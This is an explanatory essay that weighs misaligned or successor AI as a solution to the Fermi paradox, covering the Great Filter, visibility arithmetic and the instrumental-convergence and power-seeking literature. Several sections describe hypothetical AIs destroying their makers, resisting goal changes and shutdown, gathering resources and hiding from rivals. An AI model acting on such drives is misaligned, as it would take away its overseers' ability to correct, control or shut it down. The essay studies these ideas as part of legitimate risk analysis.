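# Misaligned artificial intelligence as an explanation of the Fermi paradox, and what a galaxy of unaligned AI successors would look like

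## The silent sky and what it would take for AI to explain it

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many apparent opportunities for technological civilisations to arise and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his colleagues over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. Most of the dozens of proposed answers hold either that civilisations are rare or that something stops them from spreading. One answer of the second kind is that civilisations tend to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems whose goals they cannot control, lose their lives or their power to those systems, and never become visible from afar. This idea appeared on a mailing list as early as 1996, and several authors have returned to it since 2024. The difficulty is that an AI capable of ending a civilisation may also be capable of crossing the galaxy, and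 nobody has seen such an AI.

### The paradox as an argument

Fermi published nothing on the question. The four-part argument now named after him owes more to Michael Hart, who set it out in 1975, and to the physicist Frank Tipler, who strengthened it by adding machines that copy themselves.

- There are a great many stars. Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, puts the number at about 100 billion in our galaxy and about 10²² in the observable universe, and many of them have planets.
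- There has been a great deal of time. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so a civilisation on one of them could have had a start of that length over ours.
- Travel looks feasible, at least for machines. A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material and sends them on. Hart's time for crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light, which Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts, was 650,000 to 2 million years, and Tipler's for filling it with such probes, in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026), was 300 million.
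- Nobody has come, and nothing that astronomers have looked at appears artificial.

With so many stars, so much time and feasible travel between stars, we would expect the galaxy to be settled. Since it doesn't appear to be, either one of those premises must be wrong, or the assumption that civilizations able to travel between stars would do so must be.

Most people first object at that step, since advanced civilisations might prefer to stay at home. Bostrom replies that every civilisation would have to keep that preference for ever, because a delay of fifty thousand years would be too short to matter and one expansionist civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) makes a similar argument about the members of each civilisation in *The Great Filter*. As long as a society leaves them room to differ, most can be content to stay while a few go, and those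 few are the ones who multiply. More generally, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020) state in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* that whatever prevents settlement, whether physical, economic or moral, has to apply in every planetary system, since a single exception would leave a visibly settled galaxy.

The silent sky is good evidence against large, visible, lasting expansion, but rather poor evidence against small machines. Hanson argues that we would have noticed colonists who had taken over Earth, rebuilt most of the asteroid belt, or taken apart Jupiter or the Sun. We should also know if they had heavily settled most of the nearby stars and left us alone as a nature reserve, because large numbers of solar collectors in orbit would change a star's spectrum and brightness. Our galaxy looks much like its neighbours, so it is hard to believe that the whole of it is a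 reserve among rebuilt galaxies. But a small colony in the asteroid belt could easily escape notice. We can also see only our past light cone, the part of space and time from which light could have reached us by now, and Hanson makes his claim only for the light cone of a million years ago. His claim therefore doesn't cover a civilisation that set out more recently from the far side of the galaxy.

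### The Great Filter

Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that dead matter ends up as a lasting, expanding civilisation is the Great Filter. He divides the path into nine steps, without claiming that the list is complete:

1. the right star system, with organic material
2. a molecule that reproduces, such as RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
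6. many-celled life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. the stage where humanity is now
9. an explosion of colonisation

For the arithmetic, Hanson uses a different list of eleven hurdles: nine hard biological steps, the right sort of planet around the right sort of star, and a civilisation not destroying itself. If one candidate in a hundred passes each hurdle, the chance that a given star produces an expanding civilisation is (1/100)¹¹, or 10⁻²². Hanson counts about 10²¹ stars in our past universe, so the expected number of expanding civilisations is 10²¹ × 10⁻²² = 0.1, which makes an empty sky unsurprising.

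If the ten earlier hurdles are easier and each lets through one in ten, then 10²¹ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10¹¹ civilisations reach our stage, and the sky stays empty only if fewer than about one in 10¹¹ clears the last hurdle. Our observations constrain the product of all the steps, so the easier the past steps were, the harder the future ones must be. When a correspondent on the 1996 mailing list wondered whether ruthless AI might be the filter, Hanson (1996), in *Re: The Great Filter*, answered that a filter ahead of us would leave humanity about one chance in 10²⁰ of starting a wave of colonisation.

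An observer selection effect prevents us from judging how common intelligence is by how easily life on Earth got this far. This bias arises because we can only find ourselves where observers like us can exist. Whether intelligence is common or nearly unique, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it arose. Hanson uses an example about locks to show that even the timing of past steps reveals little about their difficulty. A burglar has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and the locks take on average 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. He nearly always fails, but when he succeeds, the ten-hour and hundred-hour locks each take about a quarter of an hour, because any slower attempt would have run out of time. By the same reasoning, the fossil record can give some indication of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard each one was.

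Evidence from other planets would help more. If life began independently on two planets of one solar system, it must have begun on a great many others, and the early steps cannot contain much of the filter. Bostrom therefore hoped that Mars would prove sterile. Fossils of a complex animal would be worse news than bacteria, since they would rule out more of the steps behind us as the location of the filter. Haqq-Misra and colleagues apply this reasoning to telescope surveys. If a survey of about 60 potentially habitable planets found no sign of life, it would show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of such planets are inhabited. If it found life on all 60, and a second survey found technology on none, the same limit would apply to the share of inhabited planets that develop observable technology. That second result would suggest a filter either just behind our own stage or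 just ahead of it.

Hanson thinks most of the filter lies in biology. For it to lie ahead of us, something must stop nearly every civilisation that gets as far as ours, and few dangers would do that. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would spare some civilisations, and a collapse that sets a society back by a thousand years makes no difference on cosmic timescales. Bostrom thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually all advanced civilisations discover and that almost always ruins them, and his list of possible catastrophes includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals. AI seems to meet the first condition fairly well, as it is hard to picture a spacefaring civilisation without computers. Whether it meets the second depends on what goals such systems would have.

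### Misaligned AI and successor AI

An AI system is misaligned, or unaligned, when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, quoted in ASIS International's *2026 international safety report*, similarly defines misalignment in terms of "goals that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, or society more broadly". A system can be misaligned without malice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells a fable by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which designers want a system to make people happy, but it measures its success by the number of smiling faces. The most efficient way to score well is to fill the universe with tiny smileys, built molecule by molecule from whatever matter is available.

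*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means. If this claim, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is right, a very intelligent system would not necessarily know better than to pursue a goal we find pointless. The thesis depends on a narrow sense of "intelligence" as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A search for the best plan works equally well whether the plan is for curing disease, computing digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very simple mind cannot hold very complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also allows that there may be moral truths that would move any fully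 rational being, but a system could still be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* supports this by pointing to highly intelligent humans whose ethics do not seem to have been much affected by their intelligence. This is weak evidence about machines because, as Bostrom says, human minds form a small, tight cluster among possible minds. Stronger support comes from defining intelligence as skill at planning, which does not determine what to plan for. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) applies the point to trained systems, noting that making a model capable does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare.

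Heylighen disagrees, at least about today's AI. Language models learn human values along with human knowledge from human writing, and he thinks they need those values to tell what is relevant. An intelligence without such a guide would face more possible outcomes than any computer could evaluate. He adds that these models get their goals from users' requests and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. Both he and Bostrom could be right, since Heylighen's claim is about one way of building AI and Bostrom's is about what is possible. But the orthogonality thesis shows only that misaligned AI can arise, and it would have to arise almost everywhere to be the filter that explains the Fermi paradox. The thesis also makes part of that explanation harder, since AI systems whose goals vary freely from one civilisation to another are unlikely to all stay out of sight.

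A successor AI is an AI system, or a population of them, that continues to act after its biological makers have died out or lost power. It need not be misaligned, since its makers might hand over power willingly, or die of something else and leave it running. A misaligned AI does not always become a successor, because it could wreck the civilisation it depends on and fail along with it. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) describes a case in which AI kills nobody. He projects that falling birth rates will bring humanity to extinction over the coming centuries and supposes that the same happens elsewhere. Since machines would by then be doing much of the work, he restates the paradox as the question of why we do not see machines and AIs colonising the galaxy.

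### Four versions of the AI explanation

"AI explains the silence" can mean several things, and they ask for different, partly incompatible, facts about alien civilisations.

| Version | What happens | What must be true of nearly every civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The AI stops | AI destroys its makers and then breaks down or falls idle | Its AI is strong enough to end it but cannot keep itself going, and the end comes before any self-sustaining settlement or probe leaves home |
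| 2. The AI stays at home | AI outlives its makers and keeps running but has no wish to spread | Its AI has goals that give it no reason to spread, and neither the AI nor any copy or rival ever acquires such a reason |
| 3. The AI is too fast or too hostile | AI spreads at nearly the speed of light, or kills other life, so that no one sees it and remains | If its AI expands, it arrives almost as soon as its own light; or hunters destroy the civilisation early and leave no visible works |
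| 4. The AI is quiet | AI already fills the galaxy but is hard to notice | If its AI spreads, it keeps everything it builds too small or too faint for us to have found, even in our own solar system |

*Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) discusses the astronomer Michael Garrett's argument that AI overtakes its makers before they have settled several planets. This argument belongs with the first version if the AI then fails as well. Dougan's explanation also requires the machines to stop. He argues that they will never become conscious, will remain tools, and will stop operating once nobody is left to use them. The inference looks weak, because a probe that copies itself needs working machinery and a program, and it is unclear why it would need consciousness. Timing also matters. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*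 (2025) reports that some authors consider a filter irrelevant to the paradox if it strikes after a civilisation has built self-replicating probes, since the probes carry on without their makers.

One possible explanation is that AI stays at home. In 2024 the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed that machines might not be subject to the laws of evolution and so might lack the urge to expand. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, describes a similar idea from Sergey Popov, in which civilisations leave more and more of their large decisions to AI, and a rational AI sees little point in expansion if its main attractions are prestige and romance. The AI's makers may well survive, so this explanation doesn't require a catastrophe. Ivliev objects that a rational AI could still want a few distant outposts as insurance. *The Fermi Paradox Implies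 Domination* describes a harsher variant, in which AI judges open-ended expansion to be dangerous or immoral and suppresses it by force.

The fast or hostile version is unusual in that it does not need most civilisations to build such an AI, since one hunter could clear a galaxy. But it requires that there be no slow expansions and no hunters that settle the places they visit, because we would see even one. Hanson doubts that hunters would refrain from settling. If colonising takes few resources, a killer probe that colonises gains more probes and denies resources to its rivals.

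Ivliev describes quiet machines in the most detail. A civilisation could place one 10-kilogram probe around each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years by launching about one a year for 10,000 years, and a distant observer would notice little. But he thinks that old, stable civilisations with self-extending industry in space probably never arose within reach of us, because we should expect even one to have left artefacts in or near the solar system. How strongly their absence supports his view depends on how thoroughly anyone has looked for them.

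In every version two things have to happen. Something must remove the makers, or at least keep them from expanding, and whatever replaces them must be silent too. Suppose *N* civilisations reach our stage. Let *r* be the share whose makers AI removes, *v* the share of the remaining civilisations that become visible, and *s* the share of the successor AIs that stay silent, including those that stop working. The expected number of visible civilisations, biological or mechanical, is

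*N* × [(1 − *r*) × *v* + *r* × (1 − *s*)].

If AI removed the makers in all hundred billion civilisations of the earlier example, *r* would be 1. Even if 99.9 per cent of the successors were silent, a hundred million would be visible. More dangerous AI raises *r* but does not change *s*. Keeping the number of visible successors below one would require fewer than one in a hundred billion to be visible, which is as severe a filter as the one AI was supposed to explain.

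The two requirements are also hard to satisfy together. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion* calls it unlikely that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its creators yet have no interest in expanding. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* similarly argues that a narrower set of values would lead an AI both to eradicate its makers and to keep a small footprint. *SIA says AI is no big threat* treats the silence as evidence against powerful AI, arguing that an AI explosion elsewhere would already have visibly reorganised our part of the universe. Hanson had in effect allowed for this in 1998, when he included self-reproducing machine intelligences weighing less than a kilogram among the colonists whose absence he set out to explain.

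## The main objection: a successor AI is itself an expanding civilisation

Hanson's definition of the Great Filter does not require the lasting, expanding civilisation at the end of the path to be biological. An AI that killed its makers and then spread from star to star would have got through the filter. This is why some of the people most worried about misaligned AI think it makes the silence harder to explain.

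### The argument

The objection has four premises about AI and one about what we observe:

1. An AI that replaced its makers would want to expand, since more matter and energy would help with almost any goal.
2. It would keep working for long enough to do so.
3. It would be able to cross the distances between stars and build at the other end.
4. If it expanded, either we would see what it had built or it would have taken over Earth before humans could evolve.
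5. We see nothing of the kind, and nobody has taken over Earth.

It follows that few civilisations in the part of the universe we can see, and perhaps none, have produced such an AI. Either few civilisations reached our level, or something else stopped them before they could build one. In both cases, AI was not the main filter. The first four premises need not hold for every AI. One expanding AI could fill a galaxy, so it is enough that all four hold for a small share of a large number of AIs.

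Hanson made the point in passing in a blog post. He argued that we must allow for a future disaster that destroys our ability or inclination to make visible use of the resources in space, but that this disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". ("Unfriendly" was then the usual word for misaligned.) Lewis (2015), in *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*, quotes the remark and develops it into a full argument, which he first posted on the forum LessWrong in 2012. He reasons that if the filter lies ahead of us and misaligned AI is a major part of it, we should see other civilisations' AIs spreading across the universe, or they should already have wiped us out.

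The researcher Katja Grace had reached the same conclusion in 2010, in *SIA says AI is no big threat*. If an AI built on Earth went on to remake the reachable universe, our star would have passed the entire filter, and we would be roughly the first civilisation in our past light cone to get that far. All of the filter would then lie in the steps behind us. But if we know only that the whole filter is very large, we should raise our estimates of how hard the steps ahead are, as well as those behind. This makes it less likely that almost nothing stands between us and an expanding AI. Grace thinks the conclusion becomes much stronger under the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, had already used this assumption to argue that much of the filter lies ahead.

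Lewis's post drew a long discussion, which survives under the post's original title, *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*. Yudkowsky commented that, as far as he could recall, nobody at his institute had ever thought misaligned AI explained the filter, and that it made the problem worse. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, asked whether anyone had ever held the view Lewis was refuting. He found it absurd on its face, because it replaces an unlikely agreement among all biological civilisations not to colonise the galaxy with an equally unlikely agreement among all robotic ones. Other commenters could find little more than lists of possible solutions to the paradox. Garrett and others have since defended versions of the idea, but Shulman's objection applies to them too.

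### How silent the AIs would have to be

The quantities used earlier to count visible civilisations also give the chance of seeing none. As before, AI removes the makers in a share *r* of *N* civilisations, a share *s* of the successor AIs stays silent, and a share *v* of the other civilisations becomes visible. If all *N* reached our stage long enough ago for us to see what became of them, and the fate of each is independent of the others, that chance is

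P(silence) = [1 − *r*(1 − *s*) − (1 − *r*)*v*]ᴺ.

Suppose there were 1,000 such civilisations, that AI replaced half of them, and that nine in ten of those AIs expanded visibly. To favour the AI explanation, suppose also that no civilisation that kept control of its AI ever became visible. Each civilisation then has a 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 chance of leaving a visible AI and a 0.55 chance of leaving nothing we could see. The chance that all 1,000 leave nothing we could see is 0.55¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁰.

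For a 50% chance of silence, the probability *p* that a civilisation leads to visible expansion must satisfy (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.0007. Only half the civilisations in this example have a successor AI, so about 1.4 in every 1,000 AIs could expand, and the rest would have to stay silent.

A civilisation whose AI did what its makers wanted could also send out probes, build solar collectors and settle other stars, and we could not tell from a distance whose wishes the machines were carrying out. If such civilisations become visible as often as misaligned AIs do, then *v* = 1 − *s* and the formula reduces to *s*ᴺ, which no longer contains *r*, the share of civilisations that lose control. If nine in ten of each kind expand, the chance of silence falls to 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰, whether all the AIs are aligned or none are. We can therefore learn very little from the silence about how hard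 alignment is. Grace likewise concludes that we are less likely than we thought to colonise space, whether peacefully or horribly.

Alignment would matter only if it changed how often civilisations become visible. Aligned AIs might, for instance, respect a wish to leave the galaxy untouched. But the example with 1,000 civilisations already assumes that every civilisation in control of its AI stays invisible, and the half with misaligned AIs still make silence almost impossible.

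These tiny probabilities assume that the shares are known, but they are not. If there is a 5 per cent chance that some law of physics prevents every AI from expanding, then the chance of silence is at least 5 per cent, however unlikely it would be otherwise. An empty sky shifts belief towards the hypotheses that predicted it. Suppose someone starts out 60 per cent confident that civilisations are very rare, 30 per cent that they are common and at least some of their AIs expand visibly, and 10 per cent that they are common but their AIs never do. Silence all but eliminates the second possibility, so the first rises to about 86 per cent and the third to about 14. The AI explanation remains possible, but the rarity of civilisations would also explain the silence, so the AI explanation gains only in proportion to how plausible it was beforehand.

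### Lewis's trade-off

Lewis argues that the more confident you are that the filter lies ahead of us, the less confident you should be that expanding, misaligned AI is the main danger we face, and vice versa, although the two beliefs often go together. If the filter lies ahead, many civilisations have reached our stage and then failed. None of them left an expanding AI that we can see, so something else must usually have stopped them, and we should expect it to stop us too. If expanding AI is what usually happens to civilisations like ours, there cannot have been many of them, and most of the filter must lie behind us.

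If each civilisation at our stage has a 45 per cent chance of producing a visible AI, the formula gives about even odds of silence when there has been one other such civilisation. If there have been 100 billion, the chance per civilisation has to be below about 7 in a trillion for silence to be more likely than not.

*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* uses the trade-off as a reason for reassurance about AI. It assumes that we are not unique, so something must limit the growth of civilisations before they have scaled up by another five to seven orders of magnitude. That limit might be self-destruction, but it cannot be machines that consume resources without end. The paper's concern is therefore the Great Filter rather than the usual AI catastrophe. The reassurance does not extend beyond AI, since a filter ahead of us would be an unknown danger that stops civilisations more reliably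 than any we have thought of. The argument also assumes that civilisations like ours are common, and anyone who doubts that can instead treat the plausibility of such machines as evidence that these civilisations are rare.

In *When two existential risks are better than one*, the economist Miller (2019) assumes that the filter and misaligned AI cannot both be real dangers for us, and models what we should conclude from evidence for both. He finds that convincing evidence for both should possibly make us more optimistic than convincing evidence for one. As an invented example, suppose our method of spotting dangers is either perfect or raises the alarm about everything, and we do not know which. A single alarm would show that the method works and that we are in trouble. Two alarms would show that it raises the alarm about everything, since the dangers cannot both be real, and we would have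 no more reason to worry than before. But if we knew that the method was fairly reliable, a second alarm would usually be bad news.

The trade-off applies only to AI that expands. An AI that destroyed its makers and then broke down would leave nothing to see, so believing that the filter lies ahead gives no reason to dismiss that possibility.

None of this shows that AI is safe. Lewis himself imagines that a planet might have one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of producing intelligent life, which would then have only one chance in ten of surviving the arrival of superhuman AI. In that case biology would account for almost all of the filter, the sky would be empty, and AI would still probably kill us. We care about our chance of surviving from here, but the filter is the chance that a lifeless star gives rise to something visible. An AI that killed everyone on Earth and then colonised the galaxy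 would be a disaster for us, but it would still count as getting through the filter.

Even if AI is not the main filter, it could be a smaller one, since there may be more than one. *Beware future filters* (Hanson, 2010) starts from more than 10²⁰ visible stars, none of which has produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the whole filter must be at least a factor of 10²⁰. If a tenth of those powers of ten lie in our future, the remaining filter is a factor of at least 10², and we have less than a 1 per cent chance of starting a wave of colonisation. AI could account for all of that remaining filter if it ended 99 civilisations in every 100 and then failed to colonise the galaxy itself. It would explain very little of the silence, but we would still have every reason to fear it.

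How much Lewis's argument should reduce someone's fear of AI therefore depends on how likely they thought the earlier steps were. As an extreme example, a comment in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* argues that it would be much less surprising to learn that fewer than one planet in 10¹⁰⁰ evolves intelligent life than to learn that fewer than one civilisation in 10¹⁰⁰ avoids destroying itself. Someone who already thought intelligence might be that rare can accept that we see no aliens without changing their mind much about the future.

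### The rival explanation: hardly anyone is there

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that we should never have been confident of company in the first place. Their target is the usual way of using the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

- the number of stars that form each year
- the share of stars with planets
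- the number of habitable planets in each such system
- the share of those planets on which life arises
- the share of living planets that develop intelligence
- the share of intelligent civilisations that we could detect
- the number of years for which a civilisation stays detectable

People generally use a single best guess for each factor. This treats every guess as certain, even though some could be wrong by many powers of ten.

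Suppose, as a toy example, that the chance of intelligent life around a star is the product of nine factors, and that we know only that each lies somewhere between 0 and 0.2. If we use the best guess of 0.1 for each, the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it holds none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we repeatedly draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21.45 per cent of the time. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a few factors quite often turn out small together, which makes the product so low that no civilisation arises.

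Sandberg and colleagues apply the method to the real equation in two ways. First, they collect the values other researchers have proposed for each factor, then repeatedly pick one value per factor at random and multiply them. The average result is 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and the median is 100, but the low end spans more than 30 orders of magnitude. Second, they replace the published guesses with their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. The average is then 27 million, but the median is only 0.32 civilisations per galaxy. They then update the second set of results to account for the fact that we have found no other civilisations.

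| Method | Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | Chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers' estimates, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Their own ranges of uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| Their own ranges, after counting the silence as evidence | 53% to 99.6% | 39% to 85% |

The ranges in the last row are wide because they cover different kinds of evidence. Failing to find signals from nearby stars changes the figures by only a few percentage points. The highest figures depend on the absence of any civilisation that has settled our part of the galaxy, and on the assumption that civilisations would settle it if they lasted. Anyone who thinks AI stays at home rejects that assumption and cannot use those figures, but the 52 per cent does not depend on it.

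The silence also lowers the median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median estimate for the lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of 2 at most. When a product turns out smaller than expected, we should mainly lower our estimate of the factor we knew least about, which here is the origin of life. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon die out. They also see no need to suppose that other civilisations destroy themselves, since even if 99 per cent did, this would do little to resolve the paradox.

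"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" is weakest in how much uncertainty it assumes about the origin of life. It gives the number of times life would arise on a habitable planet a median of one, which is generous, but a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. That assumption alone implies about a 34 per cent chance that the number is below 10⁻²⁰. With a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude, the chance would be about 3 in 100,000. The paper's 38 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe therefore follows largely from its choice of standard deviation.

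They defend the choice on the grounds that we know little about the volume of suitable chemistry on a young planet, the time available, and above all the rate at which such chemistry turns into life. For that rate they cite an old puzzle about proteins. A protein of moderate size would need more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has shaped them to, and nobody knows what, if anything, had a similar effect before evolution began. This is a fair reason for a wide range, but it does little to settle whether the range should span 20 orders of magnitude or 200. The result for our own galaxy is more secure, since recombining other researchers' estimates gives 30 per cent without this assumption.

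Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors in their model as independent. They tested two ways in which the factors might not be, life spreading between planets and bursts of gamma rays, and found that both made only a modest difference. They also assume that we could detect at least 1 per cent of intelligent civilisations, which excludes a galaxy in which AI silences all but one civilisation in a billion. They acknowledge that their conclusion about where the filter lies could change if the detectable fraction were radically uncertain, or if our uncertainty about the steps behind us spanned less than seven orders of magnitude. Their paper is therefore good evidence that we can explain the silence without AI, but it doesn't measure how likely the AI explanation is.

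### Which premise each version has to deny

AI can explain the silence of a galaxy with many civilisations only if, for nearly every AI, at least one of the first four premises is false. An AI that destroys its makers and then stops either does not last or could never build machines able to reach another star. One that stays at home lacks the motive to expand. An AI that spreads at nearly the speed of light has the motive, the endurance and the ability, but we would see it only shortly before it arrived. *AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* supposes that AI could even travel faster than light, which known physics gives us no reason to expect. The fourth premise also fails for AIs that hunt and kill young civilisations and leave no visible works, as long as they have not yet found us.

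The quiet AI explanation also requires the fourth premise to be false, and it needs a reason why an AI that already fills the galaxy has left Earth alone. *The Dark Planet* suggests that a very efficient computer might look like cold, dead rock, or that an AI might hide for fear of older and stronger rivals. It also suggests that a mind running millions of times faster than ours might find the physical universe intolerably slow and turn inward. That last idea fits better with the explanation that AIs stay at home, because a mind that turned inward would have no motive to expand.

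No single premise has to fail completely. Suppose that only one successor AI in ten wants to expand, one in ten lasts long enough, and one in ten is able to, and that these are independent. Then one AI in 1,000 expands. In the example with 1,000 civilisations, half of them replaced by AI, the chance of silence rises from 2 × 10⁻²⁶⁰ to about 61 per cent. With 100 billion civilisations, about 50 million AIs would still be visible.

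## Which goals would make an AI spread through the galaxy

An AI able to cross the galaxy will do so only if that serves one of its goals. The argument that almost any goal would lead it to spread through the galaxy starts with a thought experiment about paperclips. Philosophers have since criticized the argument, mostly because of what it implies for humanity, and several of their objections are weaker when the AI is expanding into empty space.

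### From paperclips to other stars

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagines well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The Earth has a limited amount of metal, so a system built to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to get more from space, even though its goal isn't about space. Bostrom lists self-replicating probes among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. He also expects it to resist attempts to change its goal, because it would judge any change by the goal it already has.

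The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) used a more innocent example, a robot that plays chess, and argued that even this would be dangerous unless it were designed very carefully. More computing power would help it play better, so it should try to get more. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), on Omohundro's website, applies the same reasoning to making copies of itself, improving its algorithms and resisting changes to its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies "basic AI drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends the argument to space. Most resources are there, so such systems would want to explore it, and they would hurry because whoever reaches a region first has an advantage.

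In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom named the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some means would improve an agent's chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one example, because an agent that still exists can keep working on its goal. But Bostrom notes that software can switch bodies and make exact copies of itself, so an AI may care less about the survival of a particular machine than about the survival of its goal. Such an AI would not need to travel itself, since it could send a probe with the same goal.

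The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* compares this kind of prediction to watching a strong chess program play. We can't say which moves it will make, but we can be fairly confident that it will win. Similarly, we might expect an AI to gather resources without knowing whether it wants paperclips or diamonds. How confident we should be depends on how wide a range of goals would lead an AI to gather resources.

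### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal theory of the question. Its agent acts in a world with a finite number of states, like the squares of a board game. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the next step counts compared with the present one. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the largest possible discounted total reward. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

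They define the power of a state as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the largest total reward the agent can collect from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A switched-off agent that can never leave its state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

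The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. In a simplified example, an agent can end up switched off, running in room A, or running in room B, and the rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. Being switched off has the highest reward in two of them, so in the other four the agent does better by staying on. With 99 rooms, being switched off would be best in only one order in a hundred. More generally, if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, then under certain conditions at least as many ways of swapping the rewards favour the first action as favour the second. Therefore, for an agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run, avoiding shutdown is optimal under most reward functions.

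*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) relaxes some of these assumptions. It extends the results from optimal policies to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a formal model of Omohundro's claim about resources. Their agent divides its resources between separate regions, and how it uses them at one step determines what it has at the next. This model is closer to colonisation, but it makes strong assumptions about how resources grow.

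Turner and colleagues prove theorems about keeping options open and staying switched on, and an AI could do both for billions of years without leaving its planet. They conjecture, but do not prove, that an AI would gather resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1. Their count also treats every reassignment of rewards as equally important, although designers try to choose good reward functions. They acknowledge this, but suspect that it may be hard to find reward functions that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

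### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it so far that they permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that countries can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

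These examples are good reasons to doubt that an AI would destroy its makers, but they depend on there being a victim, and a probe that lands on a lifeless asteroid around another star takes nothing from anyone. An AI with the scruples Thorstad describes might spare its makers and still settle the galaxy, perhaps on their behalf.

Another of Thorstad's objections bears more directly on expansion. He adds to the model a region called Dreamland, which the agent can enter but never leave, and which contains many states where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most reward functions favour going there, and so that a designer could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If we reply that a clever agent would see all those states as much the same, we can no longer count states to show that it would avoid being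 switched off.

Dreamland resembles the suggestion that alien AIs have withdrawn into simulated worlds. But a paperclip maximiser would have no interest in Dreamland, however many kinds of dream it offered. Counting states is a way to reason when we know nothing about an AI's goals, but a poor guide once we know something about them.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent called Sia if her desires were completely random. He assigns a random number to every way the world could turn out, to represent how much she wants it. Given any two actions, however complicated, she is equally likely to prefer either one. When she has more than two options or makes a series of choices, he finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping her present desires, and having more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

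A preference for having more choices later can even make survival less likely. Gallow imagines that Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Playing leads to more choices, so a Sia with random desires is more likely to play, despite a one-in-six chance of dying each time.

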